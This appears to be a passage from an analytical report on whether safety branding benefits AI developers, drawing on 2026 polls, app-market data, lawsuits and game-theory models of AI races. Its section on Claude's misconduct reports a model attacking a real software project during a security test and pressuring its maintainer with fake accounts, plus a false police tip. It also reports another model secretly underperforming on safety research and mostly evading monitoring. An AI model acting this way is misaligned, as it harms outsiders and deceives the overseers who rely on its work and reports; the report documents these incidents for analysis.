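| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% | 27% |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |

Pew's increase is small enough to be chance. Both Pew and Gallup also found about as much worry in 2023 as in 2026, at 52% and 40% respectively, so national opinion has largely returned to its 2023 level. But in Gallup's survey, the share of people under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

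Quinnipiac also found that 76% of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. Gioino presents this as distrust of AI in general, but someone who checks a chatbot's facts may not consider it dangerous. The figure had also hardly changed since 2025.

In an earlier survey by Pew Research Center (2026), majorities said AI was advancing too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports from the same survey that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% a negative one. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% distrusted companies.

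### Warnings or broken promises?

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for part of the backlash. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* reports that Baker wanted the head of such an important company to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Amodei replied that he had written roughly as much about benefits as about risks. He attributed the public's attitude mainly to a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry (quoted in Willison, 2026).

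Amodei also accepted that the industry was partly to blame. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world, according to Fortune (2026). He thought they would win back trust by actually curing diseases, not through a "glitzy marketing campaign."

The polls cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers. Someone who thinks AI does more harm than good may have heard Amodei's warnings, or may have expected AI to cure cancer and been disappointed to get a chatbot. Similarly, the 79% of Americans in Gallup's survey who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs could have got the idea from Amodei or from their employers. Companies gave AI as the reason for 43% of US job cuts in May, according to a report cited by Fast Company Middle East.

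In Pew's surveys, most of the rise in concern about AI came between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and several prominent researchers began to warn of disaster. Pew and Quinnipiac finished their 2026 interviews before Anthropic announced the hard-questions campaign on July 9, so it cannot explain their results.

An experiment would be more informative. Anthropic could show the advertisement to a random half of several thousand people and a neutral film to the rest, then ask everyone what they thought of AI, Claude and ChatGPT. If opinions of Claude rose and opinions of ChatGPT stayed the same, the company could advertise safety without much harm to the industry. If opinions of both fell, Gioino would be right. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

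Whatever caused the distrust, it has not kept people away from AI. Tech Newsday reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. The distrust may instead hurt the industry through politics. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69%, and 65% opposed having an AI data center in their community. In the earlier formula, fear may raise the cost of new rules (*C*) well before it reduces demand (*h*).

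### Can buyers check a safety claim?

Advertising would be less of a problem if buyers could look up which developers are careful, as car buyers can look up crash-test results. The closest equivalent is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A panel of outside experts grades each company on its published policies, its test results and its answers to a questionnaire. The grades cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

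In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which means preparing for AI that could escape human control. The Ethical Tech Project's *Ethical Tech is Good for Business* quotes a headline calling the top three "just C students", but concludes that safety is a competitive advantage.

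These grades would have given a bank little reason to choose Anthropic over OpenAI. The bank might also care a lot about data protection and very little about existential safety, but the overall grade combines them. The panel relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful company that keeps its methods secret may do worse than a careless one with good documents.

The grades also go out of date quickly. A carmaker sells much the same model for years after its crash test, but none of the models that brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 existed when the panel met.

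Lack of access is a further obstacle. According to Prepare for AI, a consultant's blog, Heidy Khlaaf complained that Anthropic announces security research without comparing its tools to existing ones or saying how often they raise false alarms. Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. When the company withholds a model on safety grounds, it may look responsible, but outside experts cannot test what it says about the model. Withholding a dangerous model may still be right, but buyers then have to take more on trust.

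### Does Anthropic live up to its brand?

Outsiders can't inspect much of Anthropic's work, so they judge the company partly by whether it keeps its promises. One of its most specific promises was to delay dangerous models. The February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy made that promise depend on Anthropic having a lead over competitors.

Critics saw Anthropic giving up a promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. The new version also commits the company to regular public reports on the risks of its models. Kaplan's argument is reasonable as a judgment about what one company can achieve, but it weakens the claim that Anthropic is different, because customers can now expect the company to hold back only when competition allows.

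Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, resigned on September 8. In a resignation post, Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward AI that improves itself. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A similar resignation post by the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million views.

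Coxon's accusation was bad for Anthropic's brand, but it gave customers no reason to move to OpenAI. It may have hurt the industry more because it came from Anthropic. People who believe the most careful company is reckless will probably think worse of the others too.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) rejects the suspicion that all this was a stunt, because no bank preparing a share offering would want such headlines. Its simpler explanation is that a company that recruits people who fear extinction will sometimes employ people who act on that fear.

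Coxon returned in November to speak at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the company's first day of trading. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, says many colleagues consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. He told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler did not say how many researchers share this view. He has since co-founded an organization that sets safety standards for AI companies. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company still puts "safety and humans at the center".

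Both sides could be right about different things. Adler and Coxon are worried about catastrophic safety, and neither argued that Claude leaks customers' data or invents more facts than its competitors. A hospital could agree with everything they say and still find Claude the safest model for its patients' records. But Anthropic uses "safety" for both kinds of risk, so a customer who loses faith in its handling of one may well doubt its handling of the other.

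### When a safety claim becomes evidence of deception

Developers can also be sued over their safety promises. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

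State consumer-protection laws generally forbid companies from misleading buyers about things that matter to them. In many states, an attorney general does not have to prove that a particular customer believed the claim or that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers, but its own tests show that the chatbot sometimes gives advice on self-harm in long conversations. The test results would be evidence of a dangerous product even without the advertisement, but the advertisement also makes them evidence that the developer told parents something it had reason to know was false. A developer that tests carefully will have more such results on file than one that does not test.

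A company with a good safety record can still get into legal trouble for a false advertisement. In 1990, Volvo ran an American commercial in which a giant truck drove over a row of cars and crushed all except the Volvo. The production crew had reinforced the Volvo and weakened some of the others. After the Texas attorney general investigated, Volvo withdrew the commercial and paid the state's costs. In 1991, Volvo and its advertising agency each paid $150,000 to settle with the US Federal Trade Commission.

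Injured customers may have to prove more than a state does. In September 1986, four months after Pan Am launched Alert, hijackers killed about 20 people on one of its planes in Karachi. Some victims' families said they had chosen Pan Am because of its security advertisements. An international treaty limited damages to $75,000 per passenger unless the airline's wilful misconduct caused the harm, and Pan Am argued that false advertising did not count as wilful misconduct. An appeals court rejected that argument in *Shah v. Pan American World Services, Inc* (Walker, 1998). But passengers had to show that they had reasonably relied on the advertisements, and that the hijacking would not have happened if Pan Am had provided the security it promised.

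The jury found wilful misconduct in connection with Alert but did not find that it had caused the hijacking, so the limit stood. The aviation treaty will not apply to AI cases, but if a developer promised to monitor conversations for signs of suicide and did not, a court could similarly ask whether monitoring would have saved the person who died.

The wording of a claim affects the developer's legal risk. Courts often treat a vague boast, such as "we care deeply about safety", as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. But they can compare a specific promise, such as to delete records after 30 days or to test every model for a particular danger before release, with what the company did. Lawyers will therefore tend to prefer vague claims, which give buyers less reason to choose one developer over another.

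## What happened to rivals when an AI developer got into trouble?

Between September 2025 and October 2026, AI developers faced a federal inquiry into harm to children, a scandal over sexualized images, a government blacklisting, a forced withdrawal of models, and misconduct by a model during a security test. Each event could have sent customers to rivals or harmed those rivals too.

### The Pentagon dispute over Claude

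Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. It lost the contract on February 27, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops contractors from using Claude for military work (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude and kept using it in the war with Iran.

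OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, values the deal at up to $200 million, about 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the time.

Many consumers objected to OpenAI's decision. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday, February 28, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on Friday and by another 51% on Saturday, when Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store.

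These percentages make the movement look larger than it was. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13% that Saturday, but by Sunday they were only 2% below a week earlier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of its users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

The rush to Claude was also short. *State of AI 2026*, another Sensor Tower publication (Huang, 2026), finds that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to March 5. Uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of March 9–15, at about three times their usual level. But in June the gap between ChatGPT's and Claude's downloads was still much narrower than before March.

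### Did Claude's new users leave ChatGPT?

Claude kept growing after the uninstalls peaked. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another app-tracking company, estimates each app's share of the people in the United States who use a leading chatbot app on a given day. The table combines figures from several of these briefs.

| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
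| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

ChatGPT's net loss of users would explain only about a fifth of Claude's growth from February to March, even if all of it went to Claude. Apptopia also reports that the whole market grew by 5%, so for every 100 daily users in February there were 105 in March. On that scale, ChatGPT went from 42 users to 40.6, a loss of 1.4, while Claude went from 4 to 10.5, a gain of 6.5.

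More people than that may have left ChatGPT, because newcomers could have replaced some of them. But ChatGPT had already lost US daily users for four straight months before the dispute, so some who left in March would probably have left anyway.

Data on people who use both apps also suggest that few of Claude's new users had given up ChatGPT. If most of them had, the share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT should have fallen. According to Apptopia, it rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. The June brief concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Huang writes that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude, which can also be true if the people who uninstalled it in protest were a small part of Claude's new audience.

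Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude and kept both apps spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT in the 30 days after the download than in the 30 days before. A count of users alone would not show this decline. In the three other pairings Apptopia examined, such as Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in the app they already had.

### What else could explain Claude's growth

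Claude was already rising before the contract ended. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on January 28 and, by Lee's figures, had climbed about 100 places by February 22. In EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, an Anthropic spokesperson describes an even earlier rise, from 42nd place on February 8 to the top ten on nearly every day afterward. The two accounts disagree on Claude's rank in late February, but both describe a fast climb.

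On February 8, the day of the Super Bowl, Anthropic ran advertisements mocking OpenAI. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits them with an 11% increase in Claude's daily users. Huang reports that Anthropic spent nearly 13 times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier, and that OpenAI spent at least nine times as much. Apptopia's March brief attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and app-install campaigns, and "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny".

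That brief probably understates the dispute's effect. Uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on the Saturday OpenAI announced its agreement, and the dispute is the only good explanation. Neither a better product nor a campaign that had been running for weeks would explain a jump on that day. The dispute explains much less of the rise from 4% in February to 13.1% in April, though its publicity may have introduced Claude to people who then stayed because they liked it. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%.

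The growth in Claude's app did not last through the summer. Apptopia estimates that Claude had 16.6% of US daily users in July and 14.4% in August, when its downloads were 57% below their March high. The list of apps used to calculate these shares now includes Meta AI, so the shares understate Claude's rise since April.

ChatGPT meanwhile recovered. Its website had about 6 billion visits in October, the most in a year, according to 凤凰网's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026). Estimates of its lead vary greatly depending on whether they count users or visits. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* gives ChatGPT 46.4% of the market and Claude 10.3% at the end of May, by number of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT more than 81% of visits to six chatbots, a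 share raised by people who open it several times a day.

ChatGPT was as safe for an ordinary user on February 28 as it had been the day before. The people who uninstalled it were objecting to what OpenAI might help the military do to others. Some consumers are evidently willing to put up with inconvenience for the sake of strangers, at least when they can download a free alternative in a minute. Businesses had shown little such willingness when Anthropic insisted on keeping their data.

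### Why OpenAI's leaders and staff supported Anthropic

Sam Altman conceded on March 3 that OpenAI had rushed its announcement and that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI would add language to the agreement to make its principles clearer. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* (2026), OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to its competitors, including Anthropic. Altman said publicly that the Pentagon should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

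Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities. Companies that cared only about winning customers from one another would not behave this way. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to object as well as a moral one. If the government can blacklist a supplier for refusing a contract term, it can do the same to OpenAI in the next disagreement. OpenAI also had angry users to placate, and it lost nothing by speaking up for Anthropic, since it kept the contract.

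Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. On September 25, a divided appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the supply-chain designation. Two courts ruled because the procurement law behind the exclusion sends challenges straight to the appeals court.

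In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Anthropic advertises the restrictions as safety, but the Pentagon saw them as a defect in the product.

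The ruling could affect other companies. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply-chain risk, which leaves contractors less certain of their own status. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly warns that US companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

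On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the designation still stood.

Anthropic lost a contract but gained many consumers, some of them because of the dispute. It told investors that it might lose material revenue over the government's actions, but its total revenue grew by 144% in the quarter after the designation. OpenAI, which gained the contract, lost some goodwill. Google's Gemini was not involved in the dispute, and its US downloads rose by 9% in a day at the height of it, compared with an average of 2% over the previous month.

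### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled them for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions.

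Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls this a crisis of Anthropic's own making. In the preceding months the company had warned of a "serious civilisational challenge", withheld its most powerful model, called for the whole industry to slow down, and then released the model anyway. Officials who believed the warnings had a reason to step in. But their administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, so hostility would explain the restrictions just as well.

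OpenAI's experience suggests that government hostility isn't the whole explanation. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and had no comparable quarrel with the White House. The government therefore seems to have worried about what the most capable models could do, regardless of who made them.

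A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market may not feel free to refuse that access.

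Anthropic's trouble thus spread to OpenAI in a milder form. OpenAI had to limit a new product, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. In the formula for a rival's accident, both companies incurred a cost of regulation (*C*), and Anthropic's was higher.

OpenAI does not appear to have gained many consumers from the withdrawal. Claude's daily app users in the United States peaked in June, the month its best models became unavailable, while ChatGPT's fell by 1.7%. 凤凰网 reports that visits to Claude's website stayed between 950 million and 1 billion a month from May to September. Anthropic still offered other models, and many people who use a chatbot for recipes or homework may not have noticed the change.

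Business customers had more to lose, but the available figures don't separate out the effect on them. The withdrawal took place almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew fastest. ChatGPT's web traffic began to recover in July and rose every month through October. Some of its new visitors may have wanted a more dependable supplier, but GPT-5.6 was also attracting programmers on its merits.

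Nineteen days may have been too short for businesses to change suppliers, but they learned that a US government order can suddenly remove a model they depend on. The obvious response is to have a second supplier ready, which helps OpenAI if businesses choose it. Companies outside the United States could reasonably conclude instead that every American developer carries this risk, and turn to models they can run on their own computers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar restrictions could come again.

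### Harm to children from chatbots

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The Commission can use what it learns in later cases, though the orders are not accusations of breaking the law.

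Much of the trouble leading up to the inquiry concerned three of these companies. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued Character Technologies in 2024, and the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025. Reuters reported the same month that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The Commission nevertheless included other companies with similar products in its inquiry.

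The inquiry left out Anthropic and Microsoft, along with smaller companion apps such as Replika. This is poor evidence that Anthropic was left out because of its care. Anthropic requires users to be adults and earns most of its money from businesses, so its products could harm far fewer children. Microsoft was also left out, though it had not built its public identity on safety.

In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of states wrote to 13 AI companies, including Anthropic, asking for safeguards against chatbots flattering users and encouraging their delusions. But when eight states went to court in October 2026, they sued only OpenAI.

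California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, places the same duties on companies with clean records as on those that grieving families have sued. It covers any chatbot that can meet a person's social needs over many conversations, except one that a company uses only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break.

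Rules of this kind require much bigger changes from some developers than from others. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, giving up part of its main product. OpenAI had to build parental controls. Anthropic already excluded minors, so it had less to change.

Anthropic's only arguable advantage was a lower cost. Teenagers who left Character's app could not move to Claude without breaking Anthropic's rules, so there was almost no competitive effect, however good Anthropic's reputation was. OpenAI did not visibly lose users. Huang reports that ChatGPT's app passed 1 billion monthly users in May 2026, faster than any app before it.

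### Grok's sexualized images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, some of them children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

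Governments responded quickly, directing their first measures at Musk's companies. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X. California's attorney general investigated xAI and demanded that it stop. These authorities did not block ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

Other chatbots had the same weakness as Grok. Wired had reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of women into bikini pictures. But xAI had attached its image tool to a social network, where strangers could make and circulate a picture in seconds, and it was slow to restrict the tool. Regulators could act on these decisions by xAI without deciding whether AI image tools in general were acceptable.

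New rules again affected more developers than the sanctions did. In February 2026 the British government said it would make all AI chatbots subject to the country's duties on illegal content, because existing law did not cover some of them. Developers whose chatbots had produced no such content will also have to show that they comply.

Grok's American users did not leave during the scandal. According to Apptopia's March brief, Grok's share of US daily users rose from 12% in August 2025 to over 15% in February 2026, and the proportion of users who gave up the app fell by seven percentage points over the same period. The February figure comes after the worst of the publicity. Later in the year, the same AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, also gained ground quickly among business customers in Ramp's index.

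Grok's share first slipped in March, to 13.5%, and its US daily users fell by 28.2% between April and June. Claude was growing fast by then, and the proportion of Grok users who also used Claude had risen by 171% over the first five months of the year, to 11.1%. A better rival product is the simpler explanation for Grok's decline. A delayed reaction to the images is possible, but people who were disgusted in January would be unlikely to wait until spring to leave.

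The images mostly harmed people who did not use Grok. A woman whose photograph a stranger had altered could complain to the police or a regulator, but she may have had no subscription to cancel. Some of Grok's users presumably chose it because it refused fewer requests. A developer that marketed itself on safety had little to offer them, and Claude did not produce photographic images at the time.

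### Claude's own misconduct

Anthropic has also been the developer in trouble. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet. During the test, Claude submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

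The test setup was partly to blame, because a model without internet access could not have reached a real project. But the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment, published in October. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they more often said that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

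Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* describes a series of other incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, in which Claude misbehaved on the websites of federal and local government agencies. In one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

These incidents undermined a claim of special care more than anything that happened at a rival that year. They involved deception and outsiders who had never agreed to deal with Claude. Competitors also had an obvious opportunity to exploit them, since a customer can understand a false report to the police without knowing anything about AI.

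Customers did not leave Claude when the accounts appeared. In October, visits to its website rose 23.8% to a record of about 1.25 billion, and slightly more businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic than in July. Anthropic also published its prospectus that month, and the attention this drew could have hidden a loss of trust.

Soon afterward, on November 4, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which found that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behavior.

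This fault is different and milder, since it targeted nobody outside the company. But in both cases a developer's best model quietly did something its makers did not want, and neither company fully understood why. If OpenAI's sales team had used the Philadelphia tip against Anthropic in October, it might have faced awkward questions in November. Because both companies are vulnerable to such incidents, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's, much as airlines once avoided comparing crash records.

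Disclosure also complicates the comparison, because a developer that looks hard for misconduct and reports it will appear to have more of it than one that doesn't look. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their own incidents. If customers punished developers for such reports, they would discourage the openness they need to judge developers at all. The evidence from October suggests that customers did not punish Anthropic, either because they gave it credit for honesty or because they were not paying attention.

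### Who gained and who lost

The table sorts the five cases. "Gained" means that a company did better at about the time a rival got into trouble. In most cases, something else could have caused the improvement.

| Case | Who lost | Who gained | Did the trouble reach rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | Anthropic lost a contract; OpenAI lost some users | OpenAI gained the contract; Claude gained consumers | Possibly, through the appeals court's ruling |
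| Withdrawal of two models | Anthropic | No clear winner | Yes, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 |
| Harm to children | Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta | Anthropic slightly, through lower costs | Yes, through the inquiry and new rules |
| Grok's images | xAI, mainly with regulators | No clear winner | Sanctions did not; new British rules will |
| Claude's misconduct | Anthropic's reputation, perhaps | No clear winner | No visible effect |

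Only the Pentagon dispute measurably moved customers toward a safety-branded developer. It was also the case least like an accident. OpenAI's product had not failed anyone, and consumers were reacting to a decision that one company had made and another had publicly refused to make. They could tell the companies apart without technical knowledge. No developer can count on its rivals to provide such a clear contrast again.

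Regulation spread to rivals more readily than distrust did. Officials often punished the company responsible and then wrote rules for everyone, as Barnett and King's account of regulators would predict. Developers that already did what the rules required had less to change. None of the cases shows customers abandoning AI because one developer had failed, and the US market for chatbot apps grew by 5% in the month after the Pentagon dispute.

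Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and they overlap. Claude's rise in the spring coincided with Grok's decline, an advertising war and a series of new models from every leading company. Most of the figures are estimates of consumer app use, and the contracts that would show whether a bank or hospital switched developers are private.

None of the five cases was a catastrophe. No AI system caused mass deaths or shut down a power grid, and demand for AI never fell enough to approach any developer's break-even category loss. No leading developer has yet found out whether its customers would stay after a rival's disaster.

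## Does a safety-branded developer have reason to help its rivals avoid accidents?

A developer that fears a disaster at a rival can try to prevent it by publishing its safety research, warning the rival of attacks, testing the rival's models, or slowing down so that the rival feels less pressure to hurry. Most of the benefit of preventing a rival's accident goes to others, so a developer acting only in its own interest will give only help that requires fairly little sacrifice. Developers have nevertheless helped one another in several ways, and in September 2026 the heads of the leading companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

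### What makes developers cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they published their 2019 paper, treat safety as a choice that each company makes while considering what the others will do. A company defects if it cuts its investment in safety to move faster, and cooperates if it keeps that investment at an acceptable level, though it still competes on everything else.

Askell and colleagues argue that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, gains a lot when everyone is careful, loses little when it is the only careful one, and gains little from cutting corners alone. Cooperation is also more likely if everyone loses heavily when all companies cut corners. The paper calls this last condition "shared downside", and it comes closest to shared fate.

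A made-up example shows the effect of sharing the harm. Developers A and B can each take care or cut corners, and the table gives B's earnings. In the first column of figures, cutting corners causes no accidents and lets a developer release sooner. In the second, a developer that cuts corners has accidents that cost it 2.5 on average. In the third, those accidents also cost the other developer 2.5.

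| Who cuts corners | No accidents | Accidents hurt only the developer that has them | Accidents hurt both developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only B | 12 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Only A | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |

Without accidents, B earns more by cutting corners whatever A does. The same is true for A, so both cut corners and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each by taking care. Once accidents hurt the developer that has them, B does better by taking care if A is careful (10 instead of 9.5), but not if A is careless (5 instead of 5.5). B's choice then depends on how much it trusts A to take care. With these figures, B should take care if it thinks A is more likely than not to do so.

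When accidents hurt both developers, B's choice is the same. Sharing the harm makes mutual carelessness worse for B, which favors care, but it makes being the only careful developer worse by the same amount. But A's behavior matters more to B. If B is careful, it gains 5 in the second column when A becomes careful too, and 7.5 in the third. Sharing the harm therefore gives a developer more reason to influence its rivals, even though its own reason to be careful is unchanged.

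Rivals in the American nuclear industry have acted on a shared interest in avoiding accidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and helps them share good practice. Askell and colleagues describe it as more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the program and impose real penalties. Cooperation was also easier for nuclear operators than for AI developers, because most operators sold electricity in separate territories and could not win customers from one another after an accident.

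### Why a shared disaster may not stop a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

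Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. How much a team values a rival's safe win depends on *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much teams mind one another's success. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 and plans a safety level of 0.5. The second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, which gives it about a 30% chance of a prize worth 1. If it stays behind, the leader has a 50% chance of succeeding. With an enmity of 1, the leader's success is worth nothing to the second team, so it overtakes. With an enmity of 0.25, that success is worth 0.75 to the second team, so staying behind is worth 0.375 on average. That is more than the 0.3 it could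 expect from overtaking, so it stays behind.

The leader's maximum safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2, that maximum is 0.8 if enmity is 0.25. If enmity is 1, the maximum falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

In this model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, yet the teams may still take enormous risks. Fear of a shared disaster restrains a team only if it can tolerate losing the race. Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close, which fits the model because a team with a small lead can take few precautions without falling behind.

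Distrust has an effect similar to enmity. If a developer thinks a rival's AI would probably cause a disaster, it gains little by letting the rival win, even if it wishes the rival well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders with the technology. Believing that its rivals are careless can thus lead a company both to offer customers a safer product and to hurry. In 2018, however, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", though it would first have to decide that the project was safety-conscious enough.

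The model has a single race with one prize, but real developers sell to the same businesses year after year. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Companies that deal with one another repeatedly can reward care and punish carelessness, so cooperation should be easier than in a single contest.

### A race in the laboratory

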